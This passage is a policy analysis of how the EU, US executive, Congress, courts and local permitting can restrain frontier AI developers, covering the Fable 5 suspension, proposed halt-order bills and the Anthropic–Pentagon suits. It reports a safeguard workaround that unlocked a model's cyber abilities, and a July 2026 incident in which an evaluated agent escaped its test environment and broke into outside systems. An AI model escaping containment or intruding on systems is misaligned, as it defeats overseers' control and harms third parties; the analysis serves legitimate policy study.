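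The Commission can then request that the developer comply with its duties, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Act calls this a request, but the Commission can fine a developer that refuses. Before making a request, the Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer. If the developer offers commitments that would deal with a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter.

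The maximum fine is 3 per cent of the developer's worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore owe up to €600 million, and one with a turnover of €100 million could owe up to €15 million. Developers can challenge a fine before the EU's Court of Justice, which may cancel, reduce or increase it.

These powers are too new to have much of a track record. The European Commission opened its first formal case under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, against X in December 2023 and took two years to impose a fine. By comparison, a fine on an AI developer by December 2026 would have been remarkably quick.

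The Commission has much less power before a model's release. Developers must notify it within two weeks of reaching the Act's computing threshold, or of knowing that they will, so it may learn of a model during training. They must also assess systemic risks that arise from development. But the Act largely exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and the power to restrict or withdraw a model applies to its availability in the EU, so the Commission could not order an American developer to stop using an unreleased model at its US offices.

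### What the US government has asked developers to do

The United States has no federal law like this. On 2 June 2026 Donald Trump signed an executive order on frontier models (Federal Register, *Executive Order 14409*, 2026). It gave federal agencies 60 days to set up a classified process for measuring what AI models can do in cyberattacks and cyber defence. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework that lets developers give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it.

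The order binds agencies and imposes no duty on developers. Under its terms, nothing in the section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement. Just Security, a law and policy journal, pointed out that the order also invokes no statute that would have let the administration create such a requirement.

The voluntary framework has several gaps. Its threshold is based on cyber capabilities, so a model might not be covered if its only danger is that it could help design a pathogen. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) adds that developers can decline to take part, that 30 days may be too short to find the risks, and that the order provides no new money.

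Outsiders can't check the details either. The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but did not publish it. On 9 September, a coalition of advocates asked Trump to release it (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) reports that it was still secret on 13 October.

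CAISI also relies on developers' consent. The Congressional Research Service notes that Anthropic and OpenAI had agreed to give CAISI's parent agency access to major new models before and after release. CAISI can warn a developer or another agency about what it finds, but it cannot block a release.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and executives of six companies signed on 29 September, covers more risks. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists four layers of control: monitoring of models during training and deployment, an internal team that checks the monitoring, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee. Unlike most of the powers discussed so far, these controls would apply during training.

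But the accord does not oblige the companies to adopt the controls. Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, written by a former official who negotiated binding security agreements with companies, points out that the signatories "believe" each company "should" implement them. The signatories use "will" only when promising to meet regularly and set standards. The companies choose their own auditors, and PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign White House’s Safety Pact With No Penalties Attached* notes that they need not publish the audit results.

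The Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force chaired by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, added a deadline on 3 December, when it agreed with the six companies that each would have an internal monitoring team and an external auditor by 31 December. Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, reports that missing the deadline carries no penalty.

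### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

The US government has nevertheless forced a frontier model off the market. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 to the public as a version of its Mythos 5 model with more safety filters. On 12 June 2026, ten days after Trump signed the executive order, the Commerce Department directed Anthropic to stop giving foreign nationals access to either model, whether they were inside or outside the United States and even if they worked for Anthropic. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said the company had to disable both models for every customer to ensure compliance.

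The Commerce Department therefore caused the suspension, although its letter didn't require a worldwide shutdown. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a Politico report that Anthropic had resisted requests to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily.

The immediate trigger came from Amazon. Its security researchers had reportedly found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and its chief executive told the treasury secretary (Rasser, 2026, *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*). Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked the full cyber abilities of the more advanced model.

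Anthropic disputed how serious this was. The technique it had seen was essentially to ask the model to read some code and fix the flaws. This had exposed a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, which Anthropic said other public models could also find. The government had given the company only verbal evidence, and Rasser found it unclear whether any third party had checked the claims. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the shutdown was justified.

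The legal basis was also doubtful. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that Commerce used a notice that tells a particular company it needs a licence for certain exports. The department cited a rule about military-intelligence users in countries such as Russia and China, but applied the restriction to foreign nationals from every country.

It is also unclear whether using a model over the internet counts as an export. Under the regulations, giving technology to a foreign national inside the United States is an export only if it involves a "release" of the technology. Fable 5's customers see its answers but not its weights, and Commerce has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The department's case was probably strongest for foreign employees of Anthropic who worked directly with the weights. A legal technology company sued over the order on 23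 June.

By 27 June, Commerce had allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", according to Fortune (2026), and on 30 June it lifted the controls. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had agreed in return to look for and address security risks, report malicious activity, and cooperate with the government on protocols for these and future models. Commerce said it could reimpose the restrictions if the company did not keep its commitments.

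### Whether the administration already approves releases

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 4 December 2026) says that a bill requiring approval before release would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach. If so, the United States already has a form of pre-release approval, despite the disclaimer in the June order.

The best evidence for this came two weeks after the Fable 5 directive, when OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 on 26 June to a small group of partners instead of releasing it widely, and said it was doing so at the government's request. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given the "green light" for a broad launch. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that OpenAI had surely noticed what happened to Anthropic. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should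 Be Done* (2026) also called the arrangement a de facto licensing regime, so critics on the left and the right agree on that description.

Hashim and colleagues are right that the administration greatly influenced when these models reached the public. Anthropic has since promised to give federal authorities its frontier models before release. But no law required OpenAI to wait for consent, and the government acted against Fable 5 only after it had gone on sale. Two cases from one summer are also weak evidence of a standing system, particularly when its rules are secret.

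An informal system gives developers less protection than a licensing law, which would normally specify the standards a model must meet, when the regulator must decide and how to appeal. OpenAI had no such assurances, and the public could not learn why the administration changed its mind. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration secretly choosing the Republican National Committee as a "trusted partner" before an election and refusing the Democrats. There is no evidence that this has happened, but it would be hard to detect because the framework is unpublished. The centre also accepts that restricting Mythos 5 may have been legitimate, and that another administration might have done the same.

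### Proposed federal powers

Three bills would replace this arrangement with statutory powers: the SAFE AI Act, Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act and the MONITOR Act by Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat. Hashim and colleagues report that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. The AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) and Senator Bernie Sanders's proposed ban on superintelligence work differently.

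The table combines their account with WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) and the press release on the SAFE AI Act from Rep. Sara Jacobs's office. A dash marks a point not specified in these sources.

| Proposal | Trigger | Who decides | Stage reached | Penalty | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | Any covered model that a developer wants to release | New Commerce regulator | Release | — | — |
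| SAFE AI Act | Failure to meet federal safety standards, or a serious and immediate danger | Commerce secretary; CAISI for limits on development | Development, internal use and release | Civil penalties | Halt orders almost at once; most other powers after 18 months |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | "Imminent catastrophic risk" | Commerce secretary | Development | Civil or criminal penalties for disobeying | — |
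| FRONTIER Act, revised | A dangerous model | New Commerce regulator | — | — | — |
| AI Kill Switch Act | None; developers must always have a way to shut a system down | — | Advanced systems, perhaps only once in use | — | — |
| Sanders's proposal | A system that meets the definition of superintelligence | — | Development and deployment | — | Permanent once in force |

Of the three bills, only the MONITOR Act would require a licence to release a model. Like the FRONTIER Act, it would rely on independent verification organisations to examine models. Trahan's bill is the least prescriptive because it sets no binding federal safety standards. A company could manage its risks poorly without breaking federal rules, at least until the danger was great enough for the government to step in.

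The SAFE AI Act would go furthest. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before internal use and before release. CAISI, which now works with developers at their invitation, could also limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities or what goes into developing them, and could require a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think these provisions would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research.

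The proposed AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to be able to suspend a system or cut off its users. An order to stop a model is useless if the developer can't carry it out quickly, for example because copies are running in several data centres. But developers would never have to use this mechanism unless someone had the authority to order a shutdown.

Sanders's proposal has no regulator deciding case by case, so its effect depends almost entirely on how it defines the systems it covers. According to his summary, these are systems that "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities", or that are capable enough to dominate humans. Current models exceed most people at some tasks and fail at others, so developers and officials could easily disagree about whether a given system qualifies. The government has since made the term "super intelligence" more confusing. Business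 Standard's *US AI accord* reports that an order of 29 September told agencies to use it instead of "artificial intelligence" where the law allows, and to propose a federal definition within 60 days.

None of these descriptions explains how a developer could challenge an order in court. The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act promise "due process", but a right to appeal would do little for a developer whose model stays offline for a year while the court decides. But if a court could suspend the order immediately, the emergency power might fail when it was most needed. A drafter could let the order take effect at once and require a hearing within a few days.

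The emergency power in California's November 2026 recommendations won't bind anyone unless the legislature enacts it. Even a state order could be powerful, because so many frontier developers are based in California.

### Testing the powers on the Hugging Face breach

According to Lau and colleagues, in the Hugging Face breach of July 2026 an agent under evaluation used two OpenAI models, one of them an advanced internal prototype, to escape its test environment and enter several outside systems. OpenAI said it had "intentionally not enabled" safeguards for the evaluation.

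The breach shows a weakness in rules that apply at release. OpenAI was not asking to release the prototype, so the MONITOR Act's licence requirement would not have covered it. EU rules would probably not have covered it either, because they exempt testing before a model goes on the market. The Commission could have asked questions about the second model if it was already on sale in Europe. An American export control like the one on Fable 5 could have limited which employees had access to the prototype, but OpenAI could have continued the evaluation with American staff.

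The AI Kill Switch Act might not have covered the prototype either. Cutting off users, one of the shutdown methods in the bill, does little to stop a model that has no outside users. Even if the bill applies to unreleased models, a shutdown mechanism only works once someone has noticed the problem. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, and OpenAI said on 21 July that it was. During those five days, an official relying on public information could not have known which company should receive a shutdown order.

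The July text of the FRONTIER Act applied to development, so the prototype's status would not have mattered. But the government would have had to show an "imminent catastrophic risk". Breaking into a software company is serious but hard to call a catastrophe, unless officials had reason to expect much worse. Trahan's revision might have been more useful because, according to Lau and colleagues, it expands incident reporting. With a prompt report from OpenAI, officials would have known whose agent it was.

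The SAFE AI Act fits the case best of the bills. It would require tests before internal use, and government evaluators inside OpenAI might have objected to running the agent without safeguards. Its emergency power applies to a "serious and immediate danger", a lower bar than catastrophe. It would also make developers liable for unintended actions by their models against third parties, which would have given Hugging Face a claim against OpenAI whether or not the model was on sale. But the breach happened during a test, and requiring more tests of dangerous capabilities creates more chances for such accidents, so the rules would need to cover how companies and government evaluators isolate the models they test.

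Under Sanders's ban, the breach alone wouldn't show that the prototype was superintelligent, since human hackers also break into companies. An emergency power in California could have applied if it had covered internal testing.

### Arguments for and against licensing

The best reason for requiring a licence is that publishing a model's weights is irreversible. If a published model turns out to make biological weapons much easier to build, a corrective order comes too late. Licensing also puts the burden of proof on the developer, which knows far more about its model than any official does.

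Some developers want a statutory process. After the Fable 5 directive, Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe deployments if the procedure was transparent, fair and based on technical facts. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reports that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had already proposed mandatory third-party testing. Anthropic may sincerely believe this, but a large developer also benefits from rules if it can afford to comply and a new competitor cannot.

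This is one form of regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the companies it regulates. AI regulation is especially vulnerable because most people who understand frontier models work for the companies that make them, or might want to. The regulator's design could also allow capture. In July the White House was considering an independent body to vet models with input from industry, along the lines of the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which American brokers largely regulate themselves.

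Rasser argues that the lack of a proper agency also allows a kind of capture, because in the Fable 5 case one company's unverified claims led to the shutdown of another company's product. He wants a statutory review agency with safeguards against capture and the same process for every developer. His argument answers critics who assume that without an agency there would be no intervention, but it does not show that the agency would stay independent. The safeguards would have to survive years of lobbying by very rich companies.

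Opponents also worry that politicians will misuse these powers. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that a regulatory choke point will inevitably become a tool of political power for a later administration. The concern is reasonable, though "inevitably" is too strong. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk in March 2026 after a dispute over how the military could use its models, which made it hard to tell whether the June directive was about safety. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* raised the possibility that the government simply wanted to crush a company it disliked. Published criteria and a right of appeal would make such abuse harder, but the SAFE AI Act and the July text of the FRONTIER Act both give the power to halt a model to the commerce secretary, whom the president can dismiss at will. Howard Lutnick was commerce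 secretary when he signed the Fable 5 letter.

The value of a licence also depends on the quality of the tests behind it. Before launching Fable 5, Anthropic spent weeks testing its safeguards with the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private organisations, for thousands of hours in total. The workaround that alarmed the administration still emerged after the launch. A licensing office with the same testers would probably have approved the model. Anthropic doubts that any developer can currently make a model completely resistant to such techniques. If it is right, a regulator would need to specify how much risk is tolerable, because requiring perfect safeguards would mean approving no models.

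CAISI's budget is also too small to run a licensing system. Supporters of licensing can reply that agencies usually gain expertise after they receive duties and a budget. But that takes time, and until then a licensing office would have to either delay models it did not understand or approve them anyway.

Deciding which models need a licence is also difficult. Computing power is the simplest test, because developers can measure it and estimate it before training begins. But Tech Policy Press warns that developers can stay just under a threshold, and that better algorithms let smaller training runs produce more capable models. Cheap further training can also change what a model can do after it has been checked against the threshold. Tech Policy Press recommends using computing power or a capability assessment only as a first screen, followed by tests for dangerous capabilities and for significant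 changes to the model.

If American courts treat a model's code or output as protected speech, a licensing scheme for publishing it would need clear criteria, quick decisions and access to a judge. The government would also have to justify any refusal. A secret framework with no deadline for decisions would be hard to defend by that standard.

The James Madison Institute would rather build on voluntary testing. Developers could give CAISI models with important new capabilities a few weeks before release, which would require no new law. This would be quick and cheap, and would work well with developers that already cooperate, but not with one that refused, or one that fell behind a rival and decided it could not delay its release.

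Congress could also create an emergency power without a general licensing requirement. The Center for American Progress suggests letting the president restrict a model temporarily, with mandatory disclosure, judicial review and possibly a congressional override. Most models could then be released without prior approval. The government would need good information to use this power in time, so it would rely more on incident reports and access to unreleased models than it would under a licensing system that required developers to submit evidence.

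Licensing models only at release could make internal use more attractive. A developer waiting for approval could still use the finished model to help build the next one. The longer the regulator took, the further the developer's private capabilities could move ahead of anything the public or most officials had seen. The SAFE AI Act's tests before internal use would reduce this problem, but they would also involve government evaluators in a company's daily research, where delays are more expensive and officials have to judge unfinished models.

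## Courts: injunctions, liability and review of government action

Courts can act on frontier AI only after someone sues, and they must apply existing law. In US federal courts, the plaintiff also needs standing, which means an actual or imminent injury that the defendant caused and that a court order could remedy. Fear of what a future model might do to everyone rarely qualifies. Within these limits, courts can restrain developers that break the law and governments that exceed their powers over developers.

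Courts' strongest tool is the injunction, an order to do something or to stop doing it. Winning a case isn't enough to get one. In a 2006 patent dispute involving eBay, the US Supreme Court held that the winner must also show that it has suffered irreparable injury, that money would not make up for it, that an injunction is fair given the hardship to each side, and that the order would not harm the public interest. The test tends to favour AI developers, because judges can often put a price on the harm and because shutting down a popular model would disrupt many people outside the case.

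### Copyright suits over training data

Developers copy enormous amounts of text to train their models, mostly without asking the authors. In the United States, their main defence against copyright claims is fair use, which permits some unlicensed copying. Judges consider, among other things, how far the new use transforms the work and whether it harms the market for the original.

Two federal judges in California ruled within days of each other in June 2025 on whether training AI models on copyrighted books is fair use. William Alsup held that training Anthropic's Claude models on books was fair use, but that keeping a library of millions of pirated copies was not. Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta because the plaintiffs had brought too little evidence of market harm, and he suggested that better-prepared plaintiffs would often win. The plaintiffs have asked Chhabria for permission to appeal,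 citing the divergent rulings, according to Law360's *Meta AI Order Offers Novel Question For 9th Circ., Authors Say*.

Anthropic settled the piracy claim in 2025 for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of some 480,000 books. The law allows damages of $750 to $150,000 per work, so a jury could in theory have awarded from $360 million to $72 billion. The threat was serious because the case was a class action, and few authors would have sued alone over one book. Anthropic had to destroy the pirated files, but it did not have to delete or retrain its models.

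Some authors opted out of the settlement and are still suing Anthropic, which says they missed a three-year deadline (Law360's *Anthropic Says Authors' New AI Copyright Claims Fall Flat*). In another case, a judge told a group of writers to sue Anthropic, Apple, Google, Perplexity, Nvidia and xAI separately (Law360's *Anthropic, Other Tech Giants Get Authors' Copyright Suit Split*). Litigating six cases costs more than litigating one, which helps defendants with the money to wait.

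The US Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit upheld a ruling that Ross, a defunct legal research startup, infringed copyright by training its system on summaries from the Westlaw database. On 2 December 2026 it refused to rehear the case (Moreno, 2026, *3rd Circ. Won't Rehear Ross' Westlaw AI Copyright Appeal*). Ross's search tool competed with Westlaw, so the decision is weaker precedent for claims against general chatbots.

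In September the Ninth Circuit rejected a claim by programmers whose code GitHub and OpenAI had used to build a coding assistant. The programmers said the assistant could reproduce their code without its copyright notices. According to National Law Review's *New Code, Old Rules* (2026), the judges found this risk substantial enough to give the programmers standing, but held that the assistant had not "removed" notices from newly generated code. They did not decide whether such code infringes copyright.

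The largest pending American copyright case over AI combines suits against OpenAI by the New York Times and others. The US government has filed a statement urging the court to treat training, considered separately from a model's output, as highly transformative fair use. The government also warned that compulsory licensing could slow American developers and help foreign ones, according to Mondaq's *U.S. Government Backs Fair Use For AI Training In OpenAI Copyright Litigation*. The statement does not bind the judge. The Copyright Office took a more cautious view in May 2025, after which the administration tried to remove its head, Shira Perlmutter. In June 2026 the Supreme Court let her stay in office while she contests the removal.

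European courts have disagreed about whether a model contains copies of the works it was trained on. In November 2025 the High Court in London held that Stability AI's image generator was not an infringing copy of Getty Images' photographs, because its weights did not store them. Getty had dropped its claim about the training itself because it lacked evidence that any of it took place in Britain. A week later a Munich court found that OpenAI's models had memorised the lyrics of nine German songs and that this was unlawful copying. The court ordered OpenAI to stop and to pay damages, but the ruling was open to appeal.

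The disagreement over whether model weights contain copies affects what a court can order. US law lets judges order the destruction of infringing copies, which could in principle include a model whose weights contain them. If the weights contain no copies, a court has less reason to order more than damages and the destruction of the pirated source files. The Munich injunction came closest to affecting a model, but it concerned nine songs, and ChatGPT remained available in Germany. In May 2025, a court in Cologne refused a consumer group's request to stop Meta from training on public Facebook and Instagram posts, a few days before Meta planned to start.

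No court in these cases has stopped a frontier developer from training or ordered it to withdraw a whole model. The developers have paid, deleted files and bought more licences. A large developer can treat a billion-dollar settlement as a cost of training data, although a settlement of that size can ruin a small company.

### Product liability and chatbots

Families have brought a different kind of suit, arguing that chatbots are defective products. After her 14-year-old son died by suicide in 2024, Megan Garcia sued Google and Character.AI, whose chatbots play fictional characters. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of her claims proceed. The judge treated Character.AI's app as a product for claims about its design, and declined at that stage to hold that a chatbot's output is protected speech. Character.AI barred users under 18 from open-ended chats that November, and in January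 2026 it and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families.

The parents of Adam Raine, who died at 16, sued OpenAI in August 2025. They sought damages and a court order requiring age checks and parental controls. OpenAI introduced parental controls the following month. Regulators and journalists were also pressing the company, so the lawsuit was probably only one of the causes. Settlements and voluntary changes also leave open whether a chatbot is legally a product, because no appeals court gets to decide the question.

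Liability works less well for catastrophes. If a model has a 1 per cent chance of causing $500 billion in damage, the expected damage is $5 billion. But a developer with $100 billion in assets can lose no more than that, so its expected loss is only $1 billion. Even a perfectly informed court would therefore give it only a fifth of the proper incentive to prevent the disaster. Victims would also have to prove that the model caused the harm, which could be hard if, for example, it had given a terrorist advice that was partly available elsewhere. Compulsory insurance could reduce the gap in incentives, but only legislators can impose it.

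### Challenges to AI laws

Developers can also sue to block a regulation. Their most promising argument against the state laws is free speech, because those laws mainly require companies to publish information, and the First Amendment limits the government's power to compel speech as well as ban it.

Courts review a disclosure law leniently if it requires only factual, uncontroversial statements about a company's own products, but they demand a much stronger justification if it makes the company express opinions on disputed subjects. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit found that California had probably violated the First Amendment by requiring social media companies to report how they defined hate speech and disinformation. By that reasoning, a requirement that AI developers report security breaches is fairly safe from challenge, while a requirement that they publish assessments of catastrophic risk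 is more vulnerable because experts disagree about how large the risk is.

The current test case is xAI's challenge to a California law that makes developers publish a summary of their training data. xAI sued in December 2025, days before the law took effect, arguing that it compelled speech and took trade secrets without compensation. A federal judge refused to block the law while the case continued, so it remains in force. xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, where California has defended the ruling by saying the law serves "an important governmental interest" in transparency, according to Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*. That phrase is the language of intermediate scrutiny, which suggests that the state does not want its case to depend on the most lenient standard.

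Federal preemption is a weaker argument against state AI laws for now. Courts can find a state law preempted because Congress expressly displaced it, because a company cannot obey both state and federal law, or because federal regulation leaves no room for the states. Each ground requires a federal law, and Congress has passed none on frontier models.

US federal agencies also have less room to interpret the laws they administer since the Supreme Court's decision in *Loper Bright* (2024). From 1984 until then, under the *Chevron* doctrine, courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law. Courts must now decide for themselves what the best reading is. For example, if an agency decided that an old statute covering "unsafe products" included AI models, a court could no longer accept that reading just because it was reasonable. Congress can still expressly give an agency discretion,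 and courts then check whether the agency stayed within it.

The major questions doctrine requires an agency to have clear permission from Congress before it decides matters of vast economic and political significance. The Supreme Court used it in 2022 to strike down a plan to shift power generation away from coal. In February 2026 the court held that an emergency powers law did not let the president impose tariffs, and three of the six justices in the majority relied on the doctrine. An agency that tried to license every frontier model under a decades-old statute would probably lose on this ground, but a new statute that explicitly created the licence would avoid the problem. The doctrine therefore makes it harder for agencies to act while Congress is deadlocked, and strengthens the default that developers may release their models.

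Congress made export controls harder to challenge in court by exempting most decisions under the main export control statute from the Administrative Procedure Act, the law people usually use to challenge agencies. A developer facing another order like the one on Claude Fable 5 would have to argue that the order violated the Constitution or plainly exceeded the Commerce Department's powers, which is harder than showing that the department reasoned badly.

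### Anthropic's suits against the Pentagon

Executive pressure on a developer produced the most important court cases of 2026. Anthropic's contracts barred the Pentagon from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare, but the Pentagon wanted permission for "all lawful uses". On 24 February the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he said, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or might compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

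After Anthropic refused, Trump ordered every federal agency on 27 February to stop using its products, and Hegseth said that defence contractors could do no business with it. The Pentagon then designated the company a supply chain risk under two statutes. One of them, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA), lets an excluded supplier petition the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., within 60 days (Hickey 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination*). Anthropic had to challenge the other actions in an ordinary trial court, so it filed two cases on 9 March.

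| | Trial court in California | Appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| Government action | Trump's order to agencies, Hegseth's ban on contractors, designation under section 3252 | Designation under FASCSA (section 4713) |
| While the case was pending | Judge blocked all three from 2 April | Judges refused on 8 April to suspend it |
| Decision | 27 August, for Anthropic | 25 September, for the government, 2–1 |
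| Position in late November | Permanent injunction | Designation in force; request for rehearing pending |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it, given the company no prior hearing, and exceeded its statutory authority. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sharply criticises the evidence, which consisted mainly of a four-page memorandum written after Hegseth had announced the designation. The government first argued that Anthropic might interfere with Claude during a military operation, but later conceded that the company had no access to the model once the Pentagon had installed it. The day after the designation became final, the official who wrote the memorandum emailed Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a new contract.

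Lin cancelled the designation and also issued an injunction, because cancelling the designation alone would not have stopped agencies from obeying Trump's order. She could bind the agencies that had carried out his instructions, but not Trump himself, who was not a defendant. She did not require anyone to buy Claude, and the government can still end its contracts lawfully.

The appeals court reached the opposite result on the FASCSA designation. According to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, the majority found "ample support" for treating Claude as a security risk, partly because Anthropic had trained it with restrictions that made it refuse some government requests, so a defence system built on Claude might fail when the military needed it. The majority did not require hostile intent. It also held that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic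 for rejecting a contract term, not for its views on AI policy. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress wrote the law to address threats such as foreign sabotage, not an American company that is open about its safety restrictions.

The two rulings concern different statutes, so both can stand, but the judges interpreted much the same events very differently. Lin's account of the motive is more convincing for the ban on all business with defence contractors, which had nothing to do with whether Claude worked in weapons systems. The majority's reasoning is stronger for the Pentagon's own purchases, since any customer may reject a product that will not do what the customer wants, though it is less clear why rejecting the product required a security designation. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) also notes that Anthropic had resolved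 the refusals the court cited.

The law firm adds that one win was enough for the government. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* says that contractors must keep Claude out of the defence work covered by the FASCSA order, despite the injunction in California. An executive with several legal powers can therefore lose in court over one and continue under another. Lin's injunction still mattered, because Anthropic had estimated that the measures before her could cost it billions of dollars in 2026.

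Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. The government replied on 18 November that the case raised no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*) expects the court to agree to a rehearing because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018, but three cases are a small sample and most requests for rehearing fail.

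### A hypothetical halt order

Courts can lift a halt on an AI model much more easily than they can impose one. If Congress let the commerce secretary halt models that pose an imminent serious danger, a developer ordered to take its best model offline could sue at once because it would be losing money. Some customers could sue too, as a legal technology company did over Fable 5. People who wanted the secretary to halt a model would be far less likely to succeed in court. Few could show an imminent injury of their own, and since 1985 the Supreme Court has treated an agency's decision not to enforce a law as generally unreviewable.

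The order would apply from the day the secretary issued it, unless the statute provided otherwise. To get the model back before a final ruling, the developer would need a stay, which suspends a government decision while a court reviews it. Under the test in the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the court considers whether the company has made a strong showing that it will win, whether it will suffer irreparable harm, whether a stay would injure the government, and what the public interest requires. The last two factors merge when the government is the opposing party.

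Lost revenue usually doesn't count as irreparable harm, because a defendant can pay it back later. The appeals court accepted that Anthropic's losses were irreparable because the company couldn't recover them from the government, but it refused the stay without deciding who was likely to win. It considered financial harm to one company less serious than having judges manage how the military obtained vital technology during a war.

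A developer facing a halt order would meet the same difficulty, because the government would claim that thousands of lives were at stake and few judges would feel confident enough to contradict it within a week. But Lin's decision shows how a judge without technical expertise can test such a claim. If the government called a model too dangerous for the public while its own agencies kept using it on ordinary networks, the developer would have good evidence that the danger was not the real reason for the order. Harm to customers would also count. A hospital that relied on the model, for example, could argue that keeping it online served the public interest.

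The table applies the timing of Anthropic's two cases to the halted model, counting from the day the developer sues.

| Day | If the case went as in Washington | If the case went as in California |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Offline | Offline |
| 17 | Offline | Judge blocks the order, but gives the government a week to appeal |
| 24 | Offline | Back online |
| 30 | Court refuses a stay; offline | Online |
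| 171 | Offline | Final ruling for the developer; online |
| 200 | Final ruling for the government; offline | Online unless an appeals court steps in |

If the model earned $40 million a day, the developer would lose about $1 billion over the 24 days of the faster case and $8 billion over the 200 days of the slower one. A competitor might well have released something better by day 200, so winning then would be worth much less than winning on day 24. The developer could keep using the model internally in the meantime unless the order also prohibited that.

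A government that eventually loses in court can still get much of what it wanted. The Energy Department used emergency powers to keep open a Michigan coal plant that was due to close. The D.C. appeals court struck down an order of this kind and on 4 December 2026 refused to reconsider (Goldberg (2026), in *DC Circ. Stands By Wipeout Of Energy Dept. Coal Plant Order*). The department had issued its first order for the plant more than 18 months earlier, in May 2025.

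Mistakenly staying a government order to halt a model could be worse than leaving it in force. If the developer published the model's weights the day after the stay, a later ruling for the government could not undo the release. A careful judge could restore existing customers' access while still forbidding publication.

In the EU, too, a developer that challenged a Commission decision would have to comply with it in the meantime unless the EU's courts suspended it. In Britain, judges can suspend or quash a minister's order but cannot strike down an Act of Parliament, so a halt written into an Act would be much harder to undo. Legislators in any country could also put the burden of going to court on the government, for example by making a halt order lapse after 14 days unless a judge confirmed it.

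## Local and state consent to data centres and their power supply

Siting consent is the set of approvals a data centre needs, covering zoning, environmental effects, water and connection to the electricity grid. The developer has to wait if the approving bodies do not act, which is not the case when it releases a model.

Data centres are subject to land-use and pollution laws that are much older than AI and apply to any large building. A zoning code lists what owners may build in each district, and anything else needs a special permit or a change to the code. Owners also need a permit before they install equipment that emits a lot of pollution, which can include a data centre's backup generators. One council, agency or grid operator can therefore stop a project by withholding its approval, so opponents don't have to pass a new law or prove that AI is dangerous.

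Governors can also use this default by telling state agencies to stop issuing permits. The governors of New York and Texas each paused large data centres this way in 2026.

### One campus in Wisconsin

Port Washington is a city of about 13,000 people on Lake Michigan. In August 2025 it made an agreement with Vantage, a data centre company, for a campus that OpenAI and Oracle would operate. Ballotpedia (2026), an online encyclopedia of American elections, describes a $15 billion plan for four buildings on 670 acres, which would need an estimated 3.5 gigawatts of electricity. The part under construction is about 1.3 gigawatts and should open in 2028.

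A project of this kind in Wisconsin has to pass the following steps.

| Step | Who decides | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
| Zoning and development agreement | City council | Refuse for almost any reason, or demand terms |
| Air, wetland and stormwater permits | State Department of Natural Resources | Refuse a project that fails the legal standards; otherwise attach conditions |
| Water | City water utility; the state for large withdrawals | Limit the supply, or make the developer pay for new pipes |
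| New power stations, high-voltage lines and electricity rates | State Public Service Commission | Refuse the power station or line; set the rates |
| Grid connection | The utility, the transmission company and the regional grid operator | Delay the connection until studies and upgrades are complete |

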